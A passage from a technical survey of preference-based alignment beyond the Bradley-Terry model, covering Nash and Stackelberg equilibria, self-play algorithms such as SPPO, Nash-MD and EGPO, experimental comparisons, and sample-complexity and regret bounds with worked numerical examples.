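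The same thing can happen across prompts. Suppose one model's responses score 2.5 units of reward higher than a rival's on a third of prompts and 1 unit lower on the rest. Its average reward is 0.17 higher, but it wins only 49% of comparisons. Averaging reward is right only if larger gaps also matter more, and annotators' choices cannot show whether they do.

### Five annotators and two winners

The best single response can also differ between the definitions when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

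| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by a majority, so the unpenalised equilibrium always picks A. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks responses by average win rate, so it puts B first. The fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Under these rewards, annotators would prefer A to B 42% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

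The case for B is that it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of two of the five annotators. If first, second and third choices were worth 2, 1 and 0 points, B would score 7 and A would score 6. A developer whose product has to serve all five people might well want B as a compromise.

The case for A is that more people prefer it to B, and that the reward model ranks B first only because C is in the data. Every annotator prefers B to C, which raises B's average, even though C seems irrelevant to the choice between A and B for the same reason. A general preference model avoids this dependence on C, at least with enough data and a flexible network, because it estimates each pair's probability separately. Its equilibrium then doesn't change with how often annotators compared each pair.

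Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. The equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability close to one third and changes smoothly as the groups grow or shrink, but the response with the highest fitted reward switches abruptly when one group becomes slightly smaller than the others.

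This advantage is limited. A KL penalty makes the reward-based policy change smoothly too, and without a penalty the equilibrium also jumps when there is no cycle. In the five-annotator example, the equilibrium switches from always choosing A to always choosing B as soon as the first group falls below half the population. The policy that maximises the fitted reward makes the same switch at two thirds. On either side of its threshold, each method ignores the losing group.

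With a penalty, the equilibrium can favour the same response as the reward model. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalised equilibrium for the five annotators gives B the highest probability when β is above 0.43, and A when β is lower. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.64 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.05 for C. A strong penalty again makes the opponent resemble the reference policy, and B has the best win rate against the reference policy.

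Whether mixing responses is desirable depends partly on what the probabilities mean. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a random annotator prefers one response from a single decision maker's degree of belief that it is preferable, and argues for the second reading. On the first reading, a mixed policy gives different groups some of what they want, but only by chance, because it doesn't know which group a user belongs to. On the second, there are no groups to balance, and mixing protects against an opponent who may not exist.

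### When one player moves second

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the equilibrium's randomness, which can be undesirable where users need consistent answers. They replace the simultaneous game with a Stackelberg game, in which the players take turns. A Leader produces a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to produce one that annotators would like better. The Leader aims for a response that still does well against the Follower's reply.

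In the 0.9/0.8/0.7 cycle, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader would win 30% of the time with A, 10% with B and 20% with C, so without a penalty it always picks A. It gains nothing by mixing, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. A user who dislikes A can ask for another response and get C from the Follower, then B, which completes the cycle. In experiments by Pásztor and colleagues, the Follower's responses consistently beat those of policies trained with RLHF or to approximate the Nash equilibrium, while the Leader did about as well as the approximate Nash policy.

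With penalties on both players the solution is unique, and Formenti and colleagues derived an explicit formula for it that holds for any payoff. If both penalties have weight β, the Leader's policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) / Z(y), where Z(y) = Σ_y′ ω_ref(y′ | y) · exp( P(y′ ≻ y) / β )

and ω_ref is the Follower's reference policy. Z(y) is large when many likely replies beat y. For the cycle with β = 0.1 and uniform reference policies, the Leader produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.646, 0.098 and 0.256. Nothing here refers back to π*, because the Follower's best reply depends only on the response it sees and not on how the Leader chose it.

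### Several criteria at once

The definitions so far assume one preference probability per pair. A judge may instead compare responses on several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and combining these into one number requires somewhat arbitrary weights. A Blackwell winner is the policy with the best guaranteed win rate when the opponent can choose both its own policy and the criterion. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2020 work by Kush Bhatia and others, which drew on the statistician David Blackwell.

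The guarantee can be well below one half. Suppose that A beats B on accuracy with probability 0.9, and B beats A on tone with probability 0.8. An opponent can choose to answer A and be judged on accuracy, or to answer B and be judged on tone. The policy does best by producing A with probability 4/7, which guarantees a win rate of only 33%. If the opponent had to commit to its policy first, the policy could guarantee 50% on both criteria by copying the opponent's. Methods in which a policy trains against itself rely on the guaranteed win rate being the same whichever side commits first, which follows from von Neumann's theorem when there is a single criterion but not when there are several.

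An opponent this powerful can make every policy look bad, even those clearly better than others. *Back to Blackwell* therefore adds a KL penalty that keeps the opponent close to the reference policy. With this penalty, the opponent's best reply has an explicit formula, as the Follower's does. A developer can substitute that formula into the objective and train only one policy, on whichever criterion is currently worst for each prompt.

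## Computing the equilibrium by self-play

A fixed reward scores every policy on the same scale, so if each new policy scores higher than the last, the tenth must score higher than the first. In the preference game, a response's payoff is its chance of beating the opponent, so it changes when the opponent changes. A policy can beat its predecessor, which beat the policy before it, and still lose to the policy that training started from.

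In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. The greedy version switches to the best reply in every round. On the cyclic table from earlier sections, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, a policy that always answers A would switch to C, then to B, then back to A. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026), which applies self-play to image generators, warns that such large jumps make training unstable. Practical methods therefore take smaller steps.

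### A policy that goes round in circles

The standard small step is the multiplicative weights update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( α P(y ≻ π_t) )

Here π_t is the policy after t updates and α is the step size. The update shifts probability towards responses that beat the current policy more often. The next table shows the update applied to the cyclic table with α = 5, starting from a policy that slightly favours A. At equilibrium, the policy produces each response a third of the time.

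| Updates | A | B | C | Best reply and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | C, 53% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.42 | C, 53% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 | B, 59% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.18 | A, 64% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | A, 59% |
| *Average of all nine policies* | *0.31* | *0.39* | *0.30* | *A, 53%* |

The lead passes from A to C, then to B, and back to A, which is now further ahead than at the start. A smaller step would slow this outward spiral but not stop it. Each update changes the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) from the equilibrium π* by

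log Σ_y π_t(y) exp( α P(y ≻ π_t) ) − α/2

The α/2 appears because this equilibrium ties with every policy. The first term is at least α/2, because a policy beats itself half the time and the logarithm of an average exponential is never less than the average exponent. The divergence therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless all responses do equally well.

The average of the nine policies is much closer to equilibrium than the last policy is. This is average-iterate convergence, in which the average approaches an equilibrium even if the individual policies keep circling. Last-iterate convergence means that the policies themselves approach an equilibrium. Deploying the average would mean storing every policy and picking one at random for each response, which is expensive for large language models. Developers normally deploy a single policy, so a guarantee about the average does not apply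 to the model they deploy.

### Win rates as rewards

Two groups independently used the name Self-Play Preference Optimization for methods based on this update. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls its method SPO and shows that one player is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of a policy that start out identical receive identical updates.

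In practice, SPO keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts at a task. It rewards each new attempt with its win rate against the queue and passes that reward to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The guarantee covers only the average policy. In one experiment, a simulated ant walked on a plane, and the preferences made each direction lose to the directions just ahead of it around a circle. During training, the ant's final position repeatedly moved around the full circle. Averaged over training, this matches the equilibrium, but a policy saved at any one moment would favour the direction the ant had reached.

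The second method, SPPO, adapts the update to language models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, have a preference model compare them, and estimate each response's win rate. They then fit the next policy by minimising

( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − α ( P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) )²

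This is the logarithm of the multiplicative weights update, turned into a regression. With α = 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target of 0.2, so the next policy should make it about 22% more likely. A response that wins half of them should keep its probability.

The exact update also contains a normalising constant, which the loss replaces with e^(α/2). In the example above, the replacement is 0.7% too low for the first update and 15% too low for the eighth, so the approximation is better when the responses have similar win rates.

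The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities, so training can reduce the loss while making both responses less likely. SPPO gives each response its own target. Its guarantee, however, is again for the average policy. If the network can fit every update exactly and the step size is proportional to 1/√T, the best opponent's advantage over the average of T policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

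### Making the last policy settle

A KL penalty adds a pull towards the reference policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−αβ) · π_ref(y)^(αβ) · exp( α P(y ≻ π_t) )

Near the equilibrium, the inward pull is roughly proportional to α, while the outward drift from circling is proportional to α², so the last policy settles if the step is small enough. In the example, with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and α = 5, the two effects almost cancel, and the policy circles the equilibrium about once every six updates without getting closer. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, uses an update of this kind and proves that the last policy converges at a rate of 1/T. The proof assumes that the policies' probabilities never move too far from the reference policy's, which Zhou and colleagues point out is hard to verify.

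Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed alongside the game itself, changes the opponent. Each update has two steps.

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−αβ) · π_ref(y)^(αβ).
2. Update from the mixture, using win rates against the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( α P(y ≻ m_t) ).

If the current policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time, the reference policy outputs it 50% of the time, and αβ is 0.25, the mixture outputs it 84% of the time. This opponent changes less than the policy does, which damps the circling. In the example above, each update reduces the distance to equilibrium by about a third.

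With step sizes that shrink over time, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T updates. For β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 would take about 8,000 updates. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the mixture is also hard to sample from exactly, because normalising it requires a sum over all possible responses. The practical version approximates the mixture one token at a time.

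*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) keeps the current policy as the opponent and penalises distance from both the current policy and a reference policy, called the magnet. This is equivalent to the penalised update above with its step size reduced to α/(1 + αβ). Each update divides the bound on the divergence by 1 + αβ if α is at most β/L², where L limits how fast the win rates change as the opponent changes. With L = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest allowed α is 0.1, which guarantees that the bound falls by about 1% per update.

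The penalised equilibrium usually differs from the unpenalised one, so the magnetic method solves a series of games, using each game's equilibrium as the magnet for the next. In the previous section's cycle (probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7), with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the divergence from the unpenalised equilibrium falls from 0.038 to 0.009 after the first game and 0.003 after the second. Wang and colleagues prove that this process converges but give no rate.

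The implementation differs from the theory by freezing the opponent as well as the magnet. It replaces both with the current policy after a fixed number of updates. With a frozen opponent, fully solving a round would give π_t(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/β ), rescaled to sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update with a step size of 1/β, which spirals outwards when preferences form a cycle. Stopping each round early gives a smaller step, but the convergence proof doesn't cover this version.

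Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, makes each update in two steps. It first makes a trial penalised update using win rates against the current policy. It then returns to the starting point and repeats the update using win rates against the trial policy, which approximates the opponent's next policy. With the same α and β as before, each full update roughly halves the distance to equilibrium, and three updates bring every probability within one percentage point of a third.

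The next table compares the guarantees for exact updates, where T is the number of updates.

| Method | Policy that converges | Penalised game | Unpenalised game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Average | – | 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | Last | 1/T | – |
| Magnetic | Last | (1 + αβ)^(−T) | Converges, no rate |
| EGPO | Last | (1 − αβ)^T | About 1/T |

The exponential rates would be much slower for a language model than they look. EGPO's theorem requires a step size of at most 1/(β + 2K + 1), where K is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, the bound on the divergence halves every 49 updates at the largest allowed step size. With a thousand responses, halving it takes about 14,000 updates, and a language model has vastly more possible responses than that. The last-iterate proofs also treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response, whereas changing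 a network's probability for one response changes others too.

EGPO has a practical advantage over SPPO and similar methods, which have to solve a regression problem at every round. Stopping the regression early leaves an error that the theory doesn't account for. Zhou and colleagues instead write each half of the EGPO update as a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. This equivalence requires response pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, which they could only approximate by sampling from the policy at a high temperature. They also prove that random noise in the estimated win rates limits the final accuracy without slowing the initial convergence.

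### Responses that self-play never tries

These convergence results assume that the preference probabilities are known. In training, a policy learns only about the responses it samples. If the reference policy almost never generates a response that beats the current policy, self-play may not find it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β for this reason.

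Their remedy adds a second policy, the explorer, to choose informative opponents. In each round, the algorithm looks for policies that fit the comparisons collected so far about as well as the current policy but assign very different probabilities to some untested responses. The explorer samples where these probabilities differ most. A separate term in the loss raises the likelihood of the current policy's own recent responses, which stops the next policy from moving too far. For language models, the researchers use a version called DENPO, which approximates the search for an explorer with less compute.

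Umer and colleagues' General Preference Reinforcement Learning also uses the current policy as the opponent, but it is not designed to solve the game exactly. It samples eight responses to each prompt. In each plane of the preference embedding, it averages each response's scores against the other seven. It then rescales these averages and combines them across planes to get the reward for an ordinary policy update.

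These averages, like the row averages of a score table, leave out the cyclic part of the scores within the group. A cycle therefore affects training only when the policy produces some responses in the cycle more often than others, as in multiplicative weights.

The controller that reweights the planes when one begins to dominate also strengthens the KL penalty. Umer and colleagues do not prove that this feedback loop converges, and they warn that poor settings could make it oscillate.

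### Does the general preference model explain the gains?

Munos and colleagues compared policies trained against different opponents on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Nash-MD with a 12.5% weight on the reference policy beat a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play beat it 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained only against the fixed supervised model beat it 14.8% of the time. The choice of opponent mattered, but Munos and colleagues say the experiment does not show that their approach is better than RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model were separate models that may have differed in quality.

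The policy trained only to beat the supervised model also beat it less often than any of the other policies did, at 94%. Perhaps a weak opponent stops being useful once the policy nearly always wins, because the remaining gain is too small to outweigh the KL penalty. In that case, a stronger opponent would help even if preferences had no cycles.

The magnetic method shows a similar effect. After three rounds on safety prompts, a Gemma-2B policy won 79.5% of comparisons against its supervised starting point and lost 9.6%, with GPT-4o as the judge. A policy trained without self-play won 30.1% and lost 15.7%. The rest were ties. The full method also resets the reference policy between rounds, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. Neither policy used a Bradley-Terry reward, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a general preference model was necessary.

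EGPO's language-model experiment tests the optimiser rather than the preference assumption. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B policies on safety prompts and used the same preference model for training and evaluation. EGPO's best saved policy had a 77% win rate against the reference policy, compared with 73% for Nash-MD, 73% for plain penalised self-play and 72% for the magnetic method. A different implementation of Nash-MD scored only 55%, and this 18-point gap between implementations of one algorithm is far larger than the gaps between the leading algorithms.

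In these results, the magnetic policy beat Nash-MD slightly more than half the time but had a lower win rate against the reference policy than Nash-MD did. Zhou and colleagues also see non-transitive preferences here, but all three win rates fit a ranking with the magnetic policy first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy last, so there is no cycle. The results do violate strong stochastic transitivity, which can happen even when a latent reward fits every prompt, because each win rate is an average over many prompts.

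SPPO provides a more informative comparison because DPO, a Bradley-Terry method, had been used in much the same set-up. Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used about 60,000 prompts, with PairRM, the small pairwise classifier described earlier, as the judge. The final policy had a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than 11 points above the starting model. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with repeated rounds of DPO and the same judge scored 26.4%, according to *S-SPPO* (2026). DPO with fresh responses therefore achieved most of SPPO's gain, and the remaining two points are not much larger than the standard error of a single win rate, which is about 1.6 points.

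Repeated Bradley-Terry training is also close to self-play. As an earlier section showed, a reward fitted to fresh pairs from the current policy ranks responses by their chance of beating that policy, which is also SPO's reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest that refitting the reward often enough might reach the equilibrium on average. A self-play method can likewise resemble repeated Bradley-Terry training. The image-generation method of Hu and colleagues replaces INPO's squared loss with DPO's logistic loss and uses a mixture of the reference and previous policies as its reference, so it is effectively repeated DPO with a moving reference policy.

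Cycles can't explain the gains in the experiments by Nan and colleagues, because a scalar reward model supplied the preferences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and averaged the results of three runs. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, INPO scored 45.8%, compared with 40.8% for XPO, an exploratory form of DPO that assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. XPO drew half its responses from the original reference policy, so its data were less fresh.

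DENPO's best score was 47.9%, but it needed a step size eight times the default. At the default it scored 44.3%, below INPO. INPO's score fell to 26.8% at the larger step size, so DENPO's additions, exploration and a stabilising term, made training more stable. Since DENPO adds both together, these scores don't separate their effects.

Swamy and colleagues ran the most controlled test of the preference assumption, though on small choice problems and simulated robots instead of language models. They compared SPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model updated throughout training. Both methods could query the same source of preferences and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so only the reward calculation differed. When three groups' rankings combined into a cycle over three options, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while the policy trained on the reward model usually settled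 on a single option.

SPO also learned at least as fast as the reward-model method on robot tasks where a true reward determined every preference. So when a general method performs better, that is not evidence that the preferences contain cycles. When labels were randomly flipped, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a fitted reward averages out errors that SPO passes directly to the policy.

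For language models, Umer and colleagues come closest to this kind of control. They trained the Bradley-Terry and embedding models on the same preference data and used fresh samples for both policies. The embedding-based policy's 14.6-point advantage on AlpacaEval is much too large to be sampling error. However, they compared the policies after the third pass through the prompts, when the Bradley-Terry run, which had no equivalent of the controller, was already past its peak. The controller matters more as training continues, and by the fifth pass, removing it lowered the embedding-based policy's score by 8.7 points. Stopping the Bradley-Terry run at its peak would give a fairer estimate of how much the embedding itself contributes.

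## How many comparisons learning needs, and why the general proofs are harder

The convergence guarantees for self-play assume known preference probabilities, but a real learner has to estimate them from individual comparisons by annotators. Theorists measure how efficiently it learns by sample complexity or regret. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best one. Regret is used when the learner collects comparisons during training, and is the sum of its policy's shortfall from the best one over T rounds.

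Until 2025, the best guarantees for general preference models were much weaker than those for Bradley-Terry. The rates now match, but the proofs for general models are harder because the learner must estimate a function of two responses instead of one, and its error depends on an opponent that changes with the learner's policy.

### Error against the worst opponent

With a reward, the penalised objective J(π) equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*). The shortfall of a learned policy π̂ is therefore exactly

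J(π*) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*)

Without a reward, theorists ask how badly the worst opponent can beat the learned policy. Let J(π, π′) be the first player's payoff in the penalised game. At equilibrium this payoff is J* = 1/2, so the error is

J* − min_π′ J(π̂, π′)

The worst opponent is the best reply to π̂, which has an explicit formula: π̃(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π̂)/β). Since π̂ gets exactly 1/2 against itself, the same algebra as in the reward case gives

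J* − min_π′ J(π̂, π′) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃)

Although the two errors look alike, π* is fixed, while π̃ changes with the learned policy. In the earlier cycle, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.8 and C beats A with 0.7. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, if the learned policy always answers A, its worst opponent answers C 88% of the time, and the error is 0.21. If it always answers C, its worst opponent answers B 95% of the time, and the error is 0.31. A proof therefore has to control errors in comparisons with opponents that matter only because of the learner's mistakes.

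### Estimating pairs instead of responses

Formenti and colleagues use a toy calculation to show what the second response argument costs. Annotators label every pair among K responses n times. The true preferences have latent rewards, but with a linear link in place of the sigmoid:

P(y_i ≻ y_j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j

One estimator uses each pair's own win rate and ignores all other pairs. The other estimates each reward from the K − 1 pairs that include that response, then predicts every pair from the rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is at most

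- √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) ) for the separate win rates
- √( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the rewards

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the first bound is 0.25 and the second is 0.04.

A difference between two upper bounds does not show that the actual errors differ, so we also calculate the standard errors for this example. If every probability is near one half, the standard error is 0.05 for a pair's own win rate and 0.007 for the prediction from rewards. The sigmoid is almost linear near one half, so Bradley-Terry should reduce the error by a similar amount there. The calculation doesn't cover pairs in which one side usually wins.

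Pooling helps only if the latent reward exists. If preferences are cyclic, more labels make the separate win-rate estimates more accurate, but the pooled estimate remains wrong.

Real preference models also share information between pairs. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong et al., 2026) studies a close relative of the preference embedding model. Each response has d known features, and an unknown d × d matrix combines the features of two responses into a score. Swapping the responses flips the score's sign, so the matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free entries. With 2,048 features, that is about 2.1 million, compared with 2,048 weights for a linear reward. Restricting the matrix to rank 2, which is enough to represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, leaves 4,093 free parameters, about twice as many as the linear reward has.

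### Why a KL penalty speeds up learning

Suppose that a learner estimates the reward as r̂ and uses the best policy for that estimate. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that the shortfall is at most

(1/β) · E[ (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))² ]

where the responses come from a policy between the learned one and the best one. Because the error is squared, small mistakes cost very little. For example, let two responses have a true reward gap of 1, with β = 1 and an even reference policy. Estimating the gap as 1.2 costs 0.0037, and estimating it as 1.1 costs 0.00095, about a quarter as much.

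Without the penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the higher reward. If response A's reward is higher by 0.1 and an estimation error reverses the order, the policy loses the full 0.1. Halving the maximum error only halves the maximum loss.

This difference determines how many comparisons learning needs. With n comparisons, the average squared estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The penalised shortfall shrinks at the same rate, so reaching ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons. Without the penalty, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so reaching ε takes on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 100 comparisons with the penalty and 10,000 without it.

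Regret follows the same pattern. Over T rounds, shortfalls of 1/t in round t add up to about log T, and shortfalls of 1/√t add up to about 2√T. After a million rounds, the totals are about 14 and 2,000.

Zhao and colleagues proved the 1/ε rate for direct ratings and for Bradley-Terry comparisons. They also proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² comparisons (times a term for the complexity of the reward class). The faster rate therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β, so a developer who uses a very weak penalty and wants only moderate accuracy doesn't benefit from it.

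### The first guarantees for general preferences

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether learning from preferences needs new algorithms. They did not include a KL penalty. For preferences with a latent reward, they built an interface between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the annotators' answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for an attempt at the task, the interface returns one directly if those functions all give similar values. Otherwise, annotators compare the attempt several times with one fixed baseline attempt.

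A fixed baseline is enough because the reward difference between any two options equals the difference between their gaps to the baseline. General preferences do not have this property, because the preferences for two pairs in a table do not determine the preference for the third. Wang, Liu and Jin therefore reduced the general case to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. If the preferences depend only on the final state of an attempt, each player can independently run an existing algorithm for rewards that change over time. If the preferences depend on the whole attempt, the players need a more elaborate method.

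Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added the KL penalty in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. For a fixed dataset, their algorithm collects all the preference models that fit the data about as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the highest payoff under the worst-case opponent and the worst-case preference model from that set. This caution, called pessimism, stops the policy from exploiting a response that looks good only because few annotators have judged it.

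The resulting error bound is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so the number needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε². The coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the data represent the comparisons that matter. Pessimistic reward learning requires data that cover the best policy, while Ye and colleagues' method requires data that cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent.

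For a learner that collects its own comparisons, Ye and colleagues used optimism, which favours uncertain options so that the learner learns about them. They used a second policy, the enhancer, to find opponents whose results against the main policy are most uncertain. Wu and colleagues note that this online result implies regret of order √T. Ye and colleagues included the penalty in the objective, but their proofs did not use the squared error that the penalty makes possible.

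### The greedy algorithm

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues achieved 1/ε and log T rates for both kinds of preference model without optimism or pessimism. Each round of their online algorithm has four steps.

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask an annotator to choose between them.
3. Fit a preference model to all the choices so far by maximum likelihood.
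4. Compute the penalised equilibrium of the fitted model and use it as the next policy.

The Bradley-Terry version instead fits a reward and computes the best policy for it. Both versions are greedy because they treat the current estimate as correct.

Greedy learning normally fails. Suppose A is the better of two responses but loses its first few comparisons by chance. An unpenalised greedy learner switches to B, stops testing A, and may never correct the mistake. Optimism prevents this by giving A a bonus while its quality is uncertain.

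With a KL penalty, the learner cannot drop A. As an earlier section showed, rewards between 0 and 1 can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). The same limit applies when win probabilities take the place of rewards, so every candidate policy satisfies

e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a response that the reference policy writes 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7% under every candidate policy. So the learner keeps producing A, and the new comparisons correct its estimate. The same inequality makes pessimism unnecessary for a fixed dataset, because if the data cover pairs drawn from the reference policy, they also cover every candidate policy and every relevant opponent, up to a constant factor.

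### Making two opponents match

For Bradley-Terry preferences, the squared-error bound and this inequality nearly complete the proof. The general case needs an extra argument because the learned policy was computed against one opponent but must be evaluated against another.

Let P̂ be the fitted preference model and π̂ its equilibrium policy. As before, π̃ is the worst opponent of π̂ under the true preferences. Wu and colleagues introduce one more policy, π̄, which is the best reply to π̃. The equilibrium policy π* does at least as well against π̃ as against itself, and π̄ does at least as well against π̃ as π* does. This gives

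J* − J(π̂, π̃) ≤ J(π̄, π̃) − J(π̂, π̃)

Both terms on the right have the same opponent. With that opponent fixed, P(y ≻ π̃) is an ordinary reward. The policy π̄ is the best policy for this reward, while π̂ is the best policy for the estimated reward P̂(y ≻ π̂). The earlier bound for rewards now applies, so the error is at most

(1/β) · E[ (P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π̃))² ]

The two win probabilities still differ in both the preference model and the opponent, and Wu and colleagues treat these differences separately. Maximum likelihood keeps the difference between P̂ and P small when the opponent is the same. The change of opponent is also small, because π̂ and π̃ are both best replies to π̂, one calculated with P̂ and the other with P, so they are close if the two models are close. The whole error therefore depends on the squared difference between P̂ and P, which shrinks as 1/n.

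Changing the opponent makes the constants much worse. For a fixed dataset with coverage coefficient C and a class of N candidate models, the sufficient number of comparisons is

- (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C log(N/δ)/ε for Bradley-Terry
- (8/β) · (e^(2/β) + 4e^(8/β)/β²) · C log(N/δ)/ε for general preferences

At β = 1, the factors in front of C in the two theorems are about 120 and 95,000. At β = 0.1, they are about 8 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10³⁹. The theorems have the same rate in ε, but neither would help a developer decide how many comparisons to buy.

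Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a shorter proof for the same algorithm by working directly with the divergence between π̂ and π̃. Both policies respond to π̂, so they differ only in the preference model, and the squared-error bound follows without π̄ or a change of opponent.

Lee and colleagues reach a squared bound another way, without the KL formula. Any preference model correctly predicts that a policy beats itself half the time, so the fitted model's error about π̂ against π̃ is small when the two policies are close. The penalty keeps them close when the shortfall X is small, since their distance is at most a constant times √X. If e is the estimation error, X is therefore at most about √X · e. Dividing by √X shows that √X is at most about e, so X is at most of order e². This works for any strongly convex penalty, including KL and many alternatives.

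### The exponential factor

The next table gives the online regret bounds, leaving out logarithmic terms other than those in T. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly the number of large mistakes a learner can make before its data determine the unknown function. Its value differs between the two kinds of model.

| Method | Preferences | Regret bound | Factor in β at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | (1/β) e^(2/β) · d log T | 5 × 10⁹ |
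| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | General | (e^(3/β)/β + e^(9/β)/β³) · d log T | 1 × 10⁴² |
| Greedy, Wang, Hong and Wang | General | (1/β) e^(1/β) · d log T | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Greedy, no eluder dimension | Bradley-Terry | (1/β) e^(2/β) · (log T)² | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Greedy, no eluder dimension | General | (1/β) e^(3/β) · (log T)² | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| With an exploration bonus | Either | The smaller of d/β and √(dT) | 10 |

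Most of the difference between Wu and colleagues' first two bounds was a by-product of the proof. The newer general bound has a smaller exponential factor than the Bradley-Terry bound. This does not make general preferences easier to learn, because their eluder dimension and number of candidate models can be far larger. The penalty weight β also has different units in the two settings, since one objective measures reward and the other measures win probability.

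The number of comparisons a greedy learner needs can grow exponentially in 1/β. Suppose that one response, A, beats every other response every time, and all the others tie. The reference policy writes A once in 10,000 samples. At β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy would write A 69% of the time. But if the learner assumes that all responses tie until it sees evidence otherwise, it keeps sampling like the reference policy. Each comparison uses two samples, so it needs about 5,000 comparisons to see A once. At β = 0.025, the equilibrium policy would write A 69% of the time even if the reference policy wrote it only once in 220 million samples, and the learner would need about 110 million comparisons to see it.

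This problem can arise without cycles, because a high enough reward for A also creates it under Bradley-Terry. A learner that deliberately tests rare responses can avoid it, which is why the exploration bonus removes the exponential factor shown in the table. Exploration is harder in the general case because the learner also has to find informative opponents. The explorer method of Nan and colleagues, in its theoretical form, avoids the exponential factor without fitting a preference model or solving a game in every round. A second version also reaches log T regret, but it needs additional computations that the theory assumes can be done.

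Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming that the available responses cover all directions of the feature space well enough. Their greedy bound is proportional to d⁴(log T)²/β, where d is now the number of features. The d⁴ factor is polynomial but still large, since it equals 100 million for only 100 features.

### Coverage in real language models

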